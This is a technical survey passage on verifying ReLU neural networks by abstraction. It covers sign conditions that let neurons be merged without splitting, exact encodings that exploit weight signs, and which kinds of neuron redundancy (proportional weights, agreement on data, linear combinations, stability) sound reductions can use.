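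In the two-class method, a neuron u stays whole if the products w(u,v)·s(v) of its nonzero outgoing weights all have the same sign. That common sign is then the neuron's own label s(u). Rearranged, this gives a condition on the whole network. No neuron needs splitting if every hidden neuron can carry a label, + or −, such that

sign of w(u,v) = s(u)·s(v)

for every nonzero weight from a hidden neuron u to a neuron v in the next layer, with the output labelled +. Biases play no part, and neither do the weights from the inputs to the first hidden layer, because no tool merges the inputs.

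Checking the condition takes one backward pass, since each layer's labels fix those of the layer before it, starting from the output. Suppose neurons a and b feed p and q, and the output is y = p − q. Then p is inc and q is dec. If a has weight 3 to p and −2 to q, the products 3 × 1 and −2 × −1 are both positive, so a is inc. If b has weight −1 to p and 4 to q, the products −1 × 1 and 4 × −1 are both negative, so b is dec. The network needs no split, although it has three negative weights after its first layer. Changing a's weight to q from −2 to 2 would force a to be split.

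Mixed signs are therefore harmless if they are consistent. The four-class method is stricter and would still split a and b into pos and neg copies.

Consistency is rare, however. If d neurons feed d others and no weight is zero, the layer has d² weight signs. In a consistent layer, the labels of the 2d neurons determine all of these signs, and flipping every label leaves them unchanged, so only 2d − 1 signs can be chosen freely. When 50 neurons feed 50 others, that is 99 of 2,500 signs.

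Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, reached the same count while studying a different problem. Interval bound propagation computes a range for each neuron from the ranges in the layer before, and it overestimates the range when contributions of opposite sign cancel. If h₁ = x, h₂ = x and y = h₁ − h₂, with x between 0 and 1, then y is always 0, but the computed range is −1 to 1. For networks of two linear layers without ReLUs, Mao and colleagues proved that the intervals are exact if and only if, for each input and output, the weight products along all connecting paths have the same sign. When no weight is zero, this is the labelling condition with the inputs and outputs labelled as well. Merging requires less, because it does not restrict the signs of the first layer's weights.

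The labelling condition is also stricter than soundness requires. Suppose v feeds two neurons and y = 2·ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1). One path from v to y is positive and the other is negative, so the tools split v. But y never decreases as v grows, since it is flat below v = 0, rises with slope 2 between v = 0 and v = 1, and rises with slope 1 after that. So v is inc, and a tool could merge it with other inc neurons without splitting it, provided the later layers stay as they are.

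Finding such neurons requires proving that the rest of the network is monotone in v, meaning its output never falls as v rises. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), checking monotonicity for an arbitrary trained network is co-NP-complete, as is certifying robustness. Checking every neuron of a large network would take too much computation, though checking those in the last few layers may be feasible. In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020), a mixed-integer program checked two-layer networks with 100 neurons in the first layer in under four seconds. The monotone networks trained there typically had some paths with negative weight products, so their monotonicity could not have been proved from the signs alone.

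### How one split spreads backwards

When a tool splits a neuron v, both copies keep all of v's incoming weights. Any neuron u that feeds v with a nonzero weight now feeds an inc neuron and a dec neuron with the same weight. Increasing u then pushes the output up through one copy and down through the other, so the tool has to split u as well, and then every neuron that feeds u. In a fully connected network without zero weights, splitting one neuron forces the tool to split every neuron in every earlier layer.

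The first split is almost unavoidable in a wide layer. If a neuron has k nonzero outgoing weights with random signs, all k products have the same sign with probability 2^(1−k). The chance is 1 in 2 for two weights, 1 in 16 for five, and about 2 in 10¹⁵ for 50. Training does not leave the signs random, but the result is similar even when the signs are strongly biased. If each of 50 weights independently had a 95% chance of having the sign that the neuron's label requires, all 50 would be right only 8% of the time.

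Removing connections helps mainly near the output. Suppose each neuron has just two nonzero outgoing weights with random signs. Half of the neurons in the second-to-last hidden layer then stay whole. A neuron one layer earlier stays whole only if both neurons it feeds stay whole and its own two products have the same sign. The chance of this is about 1 in 8 if these events are independent, and about 1 in 128 another layer back.

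### The last hidden layer and the choice of query

In a network with a single output, each neuron in the last hidden layer has only one outgoing weight, so it gets one label and never needs to be split, whatever the weight's sign. A single-output network with one hidden layer therefore always meets the labelling condition. In a deeper fully connected network with random signs, almost every hidden neuron before the last hidden layer has to be split. With L hidden layers of equal width, the two-class method then produces 2 − 1/L times the original number of hidden neurons, and the four-class method produces 4 − 3/L times. For ACAS Xu, this gives 550 and 1,050 neurons respectively, slightly below the limits of 600 and 1,200. NARv has to remove 250 of the 550 by merging to get back to the original size.

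This advantage depends on how one poses the query. A robustness query on a classifier with ten classes has to rule out nine rivals to the winning class. One can check each rival separately, with the difference between its score and the winner's as the single output, or combine all nine differences into one output, as in the construction with the extra neurons t₁ and t₂. If the ten weights from a neuron in the last hidden layer to the class scores are independent draws from one distribution symmetric around zero, the chance that the neuron stays whole depends on this choice as follows.

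| Query | Outgoing weights | Chance of no split |
|---|---|---|
| One rival at a time | 1 | 1 |
| Nine rivals together, differences computed directly from the last hidden layer | 9 | 1/5 |
| Nine rivals together, ten scores kept as separate neurons | 10 | 1/512 |

In the second row, the nine differences all have the same sign only if the winner's weight is the largest or smallest of the ten, which happens two times in ten. In the third row, the winner's score is dec and the other nine are inc, so the weight to the winner must have the opposite sign from the other nine weights.

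Separate queries keep the last hidden layer whole, but each of the nine needs its own abstract network because the labels change with the rival class. The saving in neurons also shrinks with depth. For MNIST networks with 256 neurons per layer, keeping the last layer whole reduces the two-class network from 1,024 neurons to 768 with two hidden layers, but only from 3,072 to 2,816 with six. In the comparison by Liu, Dong and colleagues, CEGAR-NN's initial networks for the two-layer MNIST classifier averaged more than 1,700 neurons, whereas four-class splitting with the last layer whole produces at most 1,280. If the published sizes count only hidden neurons, CEGAR-NN must have split the last layer too.

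A deep network that meets the condition for one pair of classes will usually fail it for another, because the labels change with the rival. With random weights, the queries for two different rivals of the same winner give a neuron in the last hidden layer the same label only two times in three. A neuron one layer earlier has the same outgoing signs in every query. If it feeds the whole last hidden layer, those signs can match both sets of labels only if the sets are identical or exactly opposite. A classifier with many classes could meet the condition for every pair only if its classes could be ranked so that the weights from each neuron in the last hidden layer either all rise or all fall along the ranking. Two-class networks avoid this problem because swapping winner and rival gives exactly opposite labels.

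### Networks with non-negative weights

A network with a single score meets the labelling condition by design if every weight after the first hidden layer is non-negative, because every hidden neuron is then inc. *DualApp* (2022) lists autoencoding and the detection of malware and spam among the uses of non-negative networks. A detector with one score suits this approach well, since verifying it means checking whether the score can cross a threshold.

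A classifier with non-negative weights loses the advantage when a query compares two of its scores. The comparison subtracts one score's weights from the other's, and some differences can be negative, so some neurons in the last hidden layer become dec. Every neuron in the layer before feeds both inc and dec neurons through positive weights, so it has to split, as does every neuron in the earlier layers. After splitting, the classifier can be as large as one with unconstrained weights.

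Non-negative weights also restrict what a network can compute, and the restriction is much stronger when it also covers the first layer. *On the Depth of Monotone ReLU Neural Networks and ICNNs* (Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues, 2025) compares monotone ReLU networks, in which all weights are non-negative, with input convex neural networks (ICNNs), in which the weights applied directly to the inputs can have any sign and the rest are non-negative. Neurons can be merged without splits in both kinds of network, and also in networks that meet the labelling condition with both inc and dec neurons.

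| Constraint on the weights | Functions the network can compute | Example outside the class |
|---|---|---|
| All non-negative | monotone and convex, with slopes that never fall as the inputs rise | max(x₁, x₂) |
| Non-negative except those on the inputs | convex | min(x₁, x₂) |
| Signs match inc and dec labels | can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region | none in this sense |

The maximum fails in the first row because a neuron with non-negative incoming weights can switch on but not off as the inputs rise, so the slope of the output in each input can only grow. Moving from (0.5, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.9) raises both inputs, but the slope of max(x₁, x₂) in x₁ drops from 1 to 0. Bakaev and colleagues proved that monotone ReLU networks of any size cannot closely approximate this function on the unit square. For non-negative inputs, however, max(x₁, x₂) equals ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(x₁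 − x₂), which uses two inc neurons and one negative weight in the first layer, where a negative weight does not hinder merging.

Similarly, min(x₁, x₂) equals ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) for non-negative inputs, which takes one inc neuron and one dec neuron. The last row of the table holds because networks with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region and always meet the labelling condition. Deeper networks can do the same by carrying that layer's values forward unchanged through weights of 1, from inc neuron to inc neuron and from dec neuron to dec neuron.

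Sign constraints on the weights can increase the number of layers or neurons a network needs for a given function. Bakaev and colleagues proved that an ICNN needs n − 1 hidden layers to represent the maximum of n inputs, but they report a 2026 result that two hidden layers are enough without sign constraints. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022) found that networks with non-negative weights can need many more neurons than unconstrained ones to approximate a monotone function. A network that uses non-negative weights to avoid splitting may therefore start out larger than the network it replaces. These results do not cover networks with both inc and dec labels, so the effect of the weaker condition on size and depth is unclear.

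Non-positive weights are an intermediate option. If all weights after the first hidden layer are negative or zero, the labels alternate from layer to layer and no neuron needs splitting. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) proved that non-positive weights allow more functions than non-negative ones. With convex activations such as ReLU, non-negative weights give only convex functions.

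### Verifying monotone networks

When the labels extend to the inputs, a single score rises or falls consistently with each input. Its largest value over a box of inputs therefore lies at a known corner, and one evaluation of the network there is enough for verification, without abstraction or case splitting. The output of an ICNN is convex, so its maximum also lies at a corner, but the signs do not identify which of the 2ⁿ corners for n inputs is the right one. Abstraction could help here, since all hidden neurons are inc and verification can still be hard.

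Published verification results on sign-constrained networks concern bounds rather than merging. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (2022) considers networks in which the first-layer weights from each input share a sign and all later weights are non-negative. In these networks, choosing the tightest linear approximation of each neuron separately also gives the tightest approximation for the whole network. *DualApp* reports that NeWise, the tool built on this result, is more precise than DualApp on monotone networks. *Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone* (2022) also describes NeWise as the best on non-negative networks, but says most networks are likely to have weights of both signs because they usually have several fully connected layers and serve varied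 tasks.

The experiments with CEGAR-NN, NARv and ARVerifier used ordinary benchmark networks, so they do not show how much time merging would save on a network that needs no splitting. The saving may be modest because, although such a network avoids the growth that splitting causes, its merges can still be inaccurate. For example, if y = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1, both neurons are inc and the largest output is 2. Merging them gives 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which reaches 4.

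### Balanced signs in an exact encoding

Weight signs also affect exact verification without merging, where the advice seems opposite to the advice for merging. The usual mixed-integer program has one binary variable per unstable neuron. *SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) uses the signs to decide which neurons in the last hidden layer need a binary variable.

Suppose a verifier maximizes y = 3·ReLU(t₁) − 2·ReLU(t₂), where both neurons are unstable. A linear program can represent the second neuron by a variable v₂ with v₂ ≥ t₂ and v₂ ≥ 0. Raising v₂ lowers y, so the solver sets v₂ to its smallest allowed value, ReLU(t₂). Raising v₁ raises y, so under the same constraints v₁ would grow without limit. The program therefore needs a binary variable that forces v₁ to equal either t₁ or zero. When the verifier minimizes y, only the second neuron needs a binary variable.

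Let N₊ be the number of unstable neurons in the last hidden layer with a positive weight to the output, and N₋ the number with a negative weight. Finding the largest output takes N₊ binary variables in that layer and finding the smallest takes N₋, instead of N₊ + N₋ for each. Unstable neurons in earlier layers still need one variable each, and Xu and colleagues prove that no exact encoding can avoid this unless P = NP. They model the worst-case cost of the last layer, for both bounds together, as

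2^N₊ + 2^N₋.

For a fixed total S = N₊ + N₋, the sum of the two terms is smallest when N₊ and N₋ are equal or differ by one. Xu and colleagues call such a layer sign-symmetric. If N₊ exceeds N₋ by two or more, changing one weight from positive to negative halves the larger term and doubles the smaller one, which lowers their sum. For S = 20, the sums are as follows.

| N₊ | N₋ | Both bounds | Upper bound only | Lower bound only |
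|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 1,048,577 | 1,048,576 | 1 |
| 15 | 5 | 32,800 | 32,768 | 32 |
| 10 | 10 | 2,048 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 5 | 15 | 32,800 | 32 | 32,768 |
| 0 | 20 | 1,048,577 | 1 | 1,048,576 |

Balancing positive and negative weights cuts the computation needed for both bounds by a factor of about 500 compared with weights of a single sign. Balance is not the best arrangement, however, for a single property that needs only one bound. A property of the form y ≤ c needs only the upper bound. The amount of computation for that bound is 2^N₊, which falls as more weights become negative, so the balanced layer needs 1,024 times as much as the all-negative one. Xu and colleagues' robustness query also needs only one bound, the smallest margin between the correct class and a rival.

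Balance is again best for two reasons. First, verifiers bound hidden neurons as well as the output, and for hidden neurons they usually need both upper and lower bounds. Xu and colleagues' verifier, LayerABS, treats each hidden layer in turn as if it were the last one, which spreads the saving over the network. Second, the output is used in more than one query. In a classifier with two classes, A and B, proving robustness for an image of A means bounding B's score minus A's from above, and for an image of B it means bounding the same difference from below. If the same neurons are unstable in both cases, the total work for the two queries is 2^N₊ + 2^N₋, which for a given number of unstable neurons is smallest when N₊ and N₋ are balanced.

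### Can a network be both balanced and easy to merge?

Non-negative weights suit merging on a single score and are the worst case for the balanced-sign result. But merging without splits only requires consistent signs. Suppose half of the neurons in every hidden layer are inc and half are dec, and every weight's sign matches the labels of the neurons it connects. Then each neuron after the first hidden layer receives equal numbers of positive and negative weights, and the two-class method doesn't split any neurons. If the unstable neurons are also divided equally between inc and dec, the layers are sign-symmetric too.

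| Signs after the first hidden layer | Splits for a single output | Cost of both bounds, S = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| All non-negative | none | 1,048,577 |
| Random | nearly all neurons before the last hidden layer | about 6,650 on average |
| Half inc and half dec, signs matching the labels | none | 2,048 |

Random signs are fairly close to balanced even when nobody designs them to be, so a typical network already has most of the benefit of sign symmetry but almost none of what merging requires.

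The exact encoding also affects which neurons are worth merging. When the query is only about an upper bound, the dec neurons of the last hidden layer need no binary variables. Merging them loosens the output bound without reducing the number of cases, so a tool whose back-end uses this encoding would do better to merge inc neurons in that layer.

The formula's worst-case counts suggest speedups by factors in the hundreds. The measured gains are useful but far smaller, presumably because solvers rule out most combinations early. On ten networks with 100 images each, the new encoding reduced the average time for queries that finished by 10.0% to 34.4% compared with the standard mixed-integer program. With timeouts counted at the limit of 2,000 seconds, the reduction was 1.8% to 23.5%. On seven hard queries run with a limit of 20,000 seconds, the total time fell by 41%, from about 57,400 seconds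 to 33,800.

The experiments compare two encodings on the same networks and do not vary the balance of signs. Xu and colleagues state that they have no empirical evidence that sign-symmetric networks are easier to verify.

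## Which kinds of neuron redundancy abstraction can use

Consistent signs let a tool merge neurons without splitting them first, but the result is accurate only if the neurons are redundant in some way. Researchers use "redundant" for at least five properties, and a sound method can rely on some far more than on others. In the table, all the neurons belong to one layer, and the region is the set of inputs that the query covers.

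| Kind of redundancy | Condition | Can a sound method use it? | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional weights | one neuron's incoming weights and bias are a positive multiple of another's | yes, for all inputs | none |
| Close weights | incoming weights and biases differ by at most δ | yes, if the preceding layer's values are non-negative | grows with δ and adds up over the connections |
| Agreement on data | the neurons have the same or nearly the same values on a sample of inputs | only with a bound on their difference over the region | unknown outside the sample without that bound |
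| Linear combination | one neuron's value is a weighted sum of other neurons' values | yes, if this holds over the whole region, and otherwise only with a bound on the difference | none if exact |
| Stability | the neuron is always on or always off over the region | yes, for that region | none |

### What a merge costs

The merge rule guarantees that the output does not fall, and a short calculation gives a limit on how far it can rise. Take a group of inc neurons that all feed one neuron in the next layer with outgoing weights aᵢ ≥ 0. The preceding layer supplies the values xₚ ≥ 0, so neuron i has the value vᵢ = ReLU(Σₚ wᵢₚxₚ). The merged neuron has the value t = ReLU(Σₚ Wₚxₚ), where Wₚ = maxⱼ wⱼₚ, and its outgoing weight is the sum of the aᵢ. The merge therefore raises the sum that enters the next neuron by

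Σᵢ aᵢt − Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ = Σᵢ aᵢ(t − vᵢ).

Since Wₚ ≥ wᵢₚ and xₚ ≥ 0, the sum entering the merged neuron is at least the sum entering neuron i. A ReLU has slope 0 or 1, so it never widens the gap between two sums. Hence t − vᵢ ≤ Σₚ (Wₚ − wᵢₚ)xₚ, and

error ≤ Σᵢ Σₚ aᵢ(maxⱼ wⱼₚ − wᵢₚ)xₚ.

A bias counts as one more incoming weight, from a neuron whose value is always 1. For dec neurons, the minimum replaces the maximum, and the gaps count with the opposite sign.

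For the earlier example of three inc neurons, the formula gives the exact errors at the input (1, 0), because every neuron is on there. For inputs between 0 and 1, the formula gives at most 32 for merging all three, while the largest true error is 26⅔. The formula overestimates wherever an original neuron is off, because part of the gap is then below zero and doesn't reach the output.

The gaps add up over all incoming connections, but Elboher and colleagues merge the pair whose largest single gap is smallest. Suppose the preceding values go up to 1 and all outgoing weights are 1. Merging two neurons whose incoming weights differ by 0.1 on each of 50 connections can raise the next sum by 5. Merging two neurons that differ by 1 on a single connection can raise it by only 1, yet the largest-gap rule selects the first pair.

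In the last hidden layer, the bound applies directly to the output. An error from an earlier layer can grow on the way there.

### Proportional and close weights

If one neuron's incoming weights and bias are λ > 0 times another's, its value is λ times the other's on every input, because ReLU(λz) = λ·ReLU(z). For example, if two such neurons have incoming weights (1, 1) and (2, 2) and outgoing weights a₁ and a₂, deleting the second neuron and changing the first one's outgoing weight to a₁ + 2a₂ leaves the network's function unchanged. This works without inc and dec labels, and for negative inputs too.

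The plain merge rule does not account for this. It produces a neuron with incoming weights (2, 2) and outgoing weight a₁ + a₂, so the output is 2(a₁ + a₂)(x₁ + x₂) instead of (a₁ + 2a₂)(x₁ + x₂). The error is a₁(x₁ + x₂), which equals the bound. With outgoing weights of 1 and inputs up to 1, the largest output rises from 6 to 8, although the two neurons are perfectly redundant.

Rescaling before the merge removes the error. Halving the second neuron's incoming weights and doubling its outgoing weight does not change the function, and both neurons then have incoming weights (1, 1), so every gap in the bound is zero. Rescaling also helps when weights are only nearly proportional. Merging neurons with incoming weights (1, 1) and (2, 2.2) and outgoing weights of 1 can raise the output by 2.2 on inputs up to 1. Rescaling the second neuron by the same factor of 2 first reduces the error to at most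 0.1.

Closeness is a looser condition. Chau, Křetínský and Mohr (2023), in *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks*, describe a definition by Pavithra Prabhakar, under which two neurons are δ-bisimilar if their biases and each pair of corresponding incoming weights differ by at most δ. By the bound above, merging two such inc neurons costs at most

δ · max(a₁, a₂) · (1 + Σₚ xₚ).

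With δ = 0.01, outgoing weights of 1 and 256 preceding neurons with values up to 1, this comes to 2.57. Almost identical weights can therefore produce a large error in a layer with many connections.

In Prabhakar's reduction, one neuron of a group replaces the others using its own weights, so the output can move in either direction, unlike under the inc and dec rule. Its error bound multiplies the width of the largest layer by the size of the weights and raises the result to a power that grows with depth. If the layers have 100 neurons and the weight matrices have norm 1, each further layer multiplies the bound by about 200. Chau and colleagues also object that the bound applies to one input at a time and requires the network's Lipschitz constant (the most the output can change per unit of change in the input), which is hard to compute.

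### Neurons that agree on data

Two neurons with quite different weights can still produce the same values on every realistic input. To find such neurons, Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues (2020), in *DeepAbstract*, run a sample of inputs through the network and record each neuron's values as a list. They group neurons with similar lists by k-means clustering, which sorts points into a chosen number of groups so that the distances within each group are small. They then keep one neuron per group and add the others' outgoing weights to its own. If the neurons in each group have exactly the same values on the sample, the network's output on the sample does not change.

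Neurons that agree on all the data can still differ on other inputs. Suppose that a network's two inputs are equal in every data point, like readings from two sensors that measure the same quantity. Let v₁ = ReLU(x₁), v₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) and y = v₁ + v₂. When x₁ = x₂, both neurons have the value x₁, however much data one collects. Now let the query cover all inputs between 0 and 1, a region centred on the data point (0.5, 0.5). If v₁ replaces v₂, the small network computes 2x₁, which never exceeds 2 in this region. A verifier would prove y ≤ 2.5 on the small network, but the original network violates this bound at (1, 0), where y = 3.

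The inc merge rule is sound but coarse on the same pair. The merged neuron has incoming weights (2, 0), and the output becomes 4x₁, which reaches 4. The error bound is x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2. The true error equals this bound at (1, 1), where the original network outputs 2 and the merged one outputs 4.

Bounding the difference between the two neurons over the whole region makes the data-based merge sound too. Here v₂ − v₁ lies between −0.5 and 1, so y lies between 2x₁ − 0.5 and 2x₁ + 1. This gives y an upper limit of 3, which happens to be exact. The data still help in choosing which neurons to compare, but the guarantee comes from the bound.

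Ashok and colleagues try to transfer proofs in a similar way. They analyze the small network with DeepPoly, a verifier that computes lower and upper bounds for each neuron without splitting cases. They then widen the bounds by ε, the distance between a neuron and its group's representative, and check whether the property still holds. Their theorem's proof requires ε to be at least the difference between the neurons' upper bounds over the region, but their definition measures ε on the sample. In the two-sensor example, ε is 0 but the upper bounds of v₁ and v₂ are 1 and 2, so this step of the proof fails.

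In practice ε may often be large enough, because Ashok and colleagues compute it as the Euclidean length of the list of differences, which is at least as large as the biggest single difference in the sample. But to guarantee anything about the original network, one would need to check separately that ε holds over the region.

### Why a network that one can prune may resist abstraction

Pruning removes neurons or connections to make a network smaller, and it succeeds if accuracy stays about the same. Accuracy is the fraction of test inputs on which the right class gets the highest score. The scores can change a good deal without affecting accuracy, as long as the right class stays ahead, and a few inputs on which the smaller network goes badly wrong hardly lower it.

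A bound has to hold for every input in the region, including inputs unlike any in the data set. Any error reduces the distance between the output and the threshold. The method also has to prove that the error is small, so looseness in the error estimate reduces that distance as much as a real difference between the networks would.

DeepAbstract's experiments on MNIST show how large the gap between the two kinds of redundancy can be. Ashok and colleagues first merged as many neurons as they could while losing at most one percentage point of accuracy.

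| Hidden layers × neurons per layer | Accuracy lost (points) | Neurons removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | 0.40 | 15.5% |
| 4 × 100 | 0.41 | 15.5% |
| 5 × 100 | 0.21 | 21.2% |
| 6 × 50 | 0.10 | 5.7% |
| 6 × 100 | 0.10 | 13.3% |
| 6 × 200 | 0.10 | 30.2% |
| 6 × 300 | 0.20 | 39.9% |
| 6 × 1,000 | 0.01 | 61.7% |

At a fixed depth of six layers, the share of removable neurons rose with width. Another experiment tested whether proofs transferred from the small network to the original, using the 6 × 300 network and 200 images. DeepPoly alone proved robustness for 197 of the images in 48 minutes.

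| Neurons removed (of 1,800) | Reduction | Images with a transferred proof | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 13.3% | 195 | 36 |
| 250 | 13.9% | 190 | 36 |
| 265 | 14.7% | 195 | 36 |
| 275 | 15.3% | 190 | 36 |
| 325 | 18.1% | 63 | 35 |
| 350 | 19.4% | 0 | 34 |

The network could lose about 718 neurons and still pass the accuracy test. Proofs still transferred after the removal of about 275 neurons, but none did after the removal of 350. With 350 removed, DeepPoly still proved the small network robust for 196 of the 200 images. The small network was therefore about as robust as the original, and the transfers failed because of the estimate of the difference between the two. Even the successful transfers are valid only if ε holds over the region.

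The collapse also depended on which layer lost the neurons. Removing 50 more neurons from one of the middle layers cut the number of transferred proofs from 190 to 63. Ashok and colleagues, like ARVerifier's developers, expect merges near the output to do the least harm.

They also suggest deploying the small network in place of the original, so that only the small one needs a proof. For the 6 × 1,000 network, DeepPoly timed out after an hour on the original but took less than 21 minutes on the small version. This avoids having to transfer the proof to the original network, but the proof doesn't cover that network.

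### Linear combinations of neurons

Replacing a neuron with a weighted sum of several others can capture redundancy that no one-for-one replacement can. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are non-negative, then

ReLU(x₂ − x₁) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − x₁ + x₂.

Suppose a layer contains neurons for all four terms, where the neurons for x₁ and x₂ simply pass on their inputs. No neuron's incoming weights are a positive multiple of another's, yet ReLU(x₂ − x₁) is redundant. If its outgoing weight is c, a tool can delete it, add c to the outgoing weights of ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and x₂, and subtract c from that of x₁. The function stays the same for all non-negative inputs. The subtraction can change the sign of a weight, so a tool that also merges inc and dec neurons would have to compute their labels after this step.

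An unstable neuron is rarely an exact combination of other neurons. Within the region, its value has a crease along the inputs where its sum is zero, and a weighted sum of other neurons can reproduce the crease only if one of them has a crease in the same place. In the first hidden layer, that other neuron's weights and bias must be a positive or negative multiple of the original neuron's. In the example, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has this crease. Chau and colleagues remark that exact equality virtually never occurs in real networks, so their tool, LiNNA, uses approximate combinations.

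LiNNA runs sample inputs through the network, usually part of the training data. In each layer it keeps the neurons whose values vary most, which Chau and colleagues call the basis. It uses least squares to approximate each other neuron's values on the sample by a weighted sum of basis neurons. It then moves that neuron's outgoing weights to the basis neurons in proportion to their coefficients in the sum. A scaled copy of a neuron is a special case of such a sum, and representative-based methods such as DeepAbstract can miss it.

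Chau and colleagues bound the difference between the two networks' outputs by

b(1 − aᴸ⁻¹)/(1 − a), with a = λ(‖W‖ + η) and b = λ‖W‖ε.

L is the number of layers including input and output, λ is 1 for ReLU, and ‖W‖ is the largest norm of any weight matrix. ε is the largest difference between a removed neuron and its replacement, and η depends on the weights that LiNNA redirects. If ‖W‖ = 2, ε = 0.01 and η is negligible, the bound is 0.30 for three hidden layers but 2.54 for six. The bound applies to any set of inputs over which ε is valid, so a verifier could use it if it could compute ε over the region, but LiNNA gets ε from the sample. Chau and colleagues call the theoretical bound not very practical and did not run a verifier.

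They judged LiNNA by accuracy on test images. For comparison, they also implemented a reduction based on close weights.

| Network | Images | Neurons that LiNNA removed with little loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | MNIST and FashionMNIST | about 60% |
| 6 × 50 | FashionMNIST | up to 50% |
| 6 × 200 | FashionMNIST | up to 70% |
| 4 layers of 400 or more | MNIST | 80%, against 55% with close weights |

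FashionMNIST consists of small greyscale pictures of clothes. Accuracy fell or rose on a CIFAR-10 network with three layers of 2,500 neurons, whereas it stayed level on the other two data sets. On the 3 × 100 MNIST network, LiNNA was more accurate than both DeepAbstract and the close-weights method at every reduction rate, and it took a few seconds, while DeepAbstract took minutes.

Chau and colleagues conclude that data-based similarity is preferable to weight-based similarity. That holds for accuracy, but weight-based similarity may be better for verification, because similar weights limit the error even on inputs outside the sample. They acknowledge that only weight-based similarity gives guarantees that are not limited to particular inputs.

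Their measurements on new images point to the same problem. They divided each removed neuron's error on test images by its largest error on the training images. The typical ratio was far below 1, and even with 90% of the neurons removed it stayed below 0.3 in all but one case. For some neurons, however, the largest ratio exceeded 1, so a test image produced a bigger error than any image in the training sample. Such exceptions barely affect accuracy, but a proof that relied on the sample's ε would be wrong for those images.

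### Neurons that are stable over the region

A stable neuron is linear over the whole region, which allows an exact reduction. Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023), in *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction*, delete the neurons that are always off. They replace all the always-on neurons in a layer with one new neuron for each neuron of the next layer. Connecting the preceding layer directly to the next would also remove the always-on neurons, but it would create connections that skip a layer.

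In their worked example, two inputs range from −1 to 1 and feed five hidden neurons, one always off, three always on and one unstable with value u. Substituting the linear expressions for the stable neurons gives the two outputs

y₁ = x₁ − x₂ + 1 − u and y₂ = 3x₁ + x₂ + 7 + u.

Two new neurons can supply the linear parts, but one of these parts, x₁ − x₂ + 1, can be as low as −1, and a ReLU would cut off its negative values. Raising the bias of the neuron that computes it by 1 keeps that neuron always on, and subtracting 1 at the output cancels the change. Three hidden neurons replace five, and the outputs are identical for every input in the region.

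This step replaces the k always-on neurons in a layer with n new ones, where n is the size of the next layer, so a layer of m neurons ends up with m − k + n. It saves neurons only if k is larger than n, so Zhong and colleagues start at the last hidden layer, where n is the small number of outputs. Suppose a network has ten outputs and its last two hidden layers have 256 neurons each, of which 100 are always off, 100 always on and 56 unstable. The later layer shrinks to 56 + 10 = 66 neurons, and the earlier one then shrinks to 56 + 66 = 122. Starting with the earlier layer would replace its 100 always-on neurons with 256 new ones.

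Deciding whether a neuron is stable is NP-hard. Zhong and colleagues use CROWN, a fast method of computing bounds, which may fail to recognize some stable neurons. Those neurons stay in the network, so the reduction remains exact.

Across the benchmarks, the reduced networks had on average 10.6 times fewer ReLU neurons, and 95 times fewer in the best case. The verifiers sped up much less, by an average factor of 1.5 for α,β-CROWN, 1.6 for VeriNet and 1.99 for PRIMA, which does not guarantee a definite answer. VeriNet also verified 25.9% more properties. The speed-ups are smaller than the reductions partly because removing stable neurons makes each bound faster to compute but does not change the number of unstable neurons.

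Deleting stable neurons is also a good first step before merging. As shown earlier, merging two neurons that are always off can create an unstable one, but freezing an always-off inc neuron is exact because its upper bound is zero. The number of stable neurons depends partly on how the network was trained.

### Neurons that barely change over the region

A neuron that is always off has the constant value zero. Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, extend the idea to neurons that are only nearly constant. They choose a value y and a tolerance δ and collect the neurons whose output bounds over the region lie between y − δ and y + δ. For ReLU networks they usually take y = 0. For the sigmoid function they use both 0 and 1, because the function flattens out near these values. For convolutional networks they choose the values from the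 neurons' bounds.

CORA's interval biases, described earlier, then make up for the removed neurons. If a removed neuron i has bounds lᵢ and uᵢ and outgoing weight wᵢ, it contributes the interval wᵢ·[lᵢ, uᵢ], which has width |wᵢ|(uᵢ − lᵢ). A property proved on the reduced network holds for the original throughout the region.

The formula contains neither y nor any comparison between neurons, so replacing each neuron separately with its own bounds gives the same result, although Ladner and Althoff describe the method as merging similar neurons. Similarity helps select the neurons, but the error comes only from how much each one varies over the region. For example, two neurons with identical values that range from 0 to 1 are perfectly redundant by weights, yet this method would add an interval as wide as their outgoing weights to the next layer.

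The intervals also lose the dependence between the neurons that a removed neuron feeds. Suppose v lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and feeds p and q with weight 1 each, and y = p − q. If p and q are always on, v's contributions to y cancel. After the reduction, p and q can vary independently, so y can be off by up to 0.2 either way.

Ladner and Althoff's method works for any activation function that a layer applies to each neuron separately. It bounds the outputs from both sides, so one reduced network can be used to check several properties on the same input region. The reduced network also remains valid on any smaller region inside the original, so verifiers that split the problem into parts can reuse it. The inc and dec rule bounds one output from only one side, but the bound can hold for all non-negative inputs.

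The tolerance for the 6 × 200 networks was δ = 0.005, and every image that was verified on the original networks was also verified on the reduced ones.

| Network | Radius | Neurons left |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2, 4 or 6 layers of 256, ReLU | 0.01 | 5% to 15% |
| MNIST, 6 × 200, ReLU | 0.005 | 56% |
| MNIST, 6 × 200, ReLU | 0.002 | 35% |
| MNIST, 6 × 200, ReLU | 0.001 | 29% |
| MNIST, 6 × 200, sigmoid | 0.005 | 42% |
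| MNIST, 6 × 200, sigmoid | 0.001 | 33% |
| CIFAR-10, three convolutional networks, ReLU | 0.01 | about 10% |
| ACAS Xu, 6 × 50, ReLU | one safety property | 61% |

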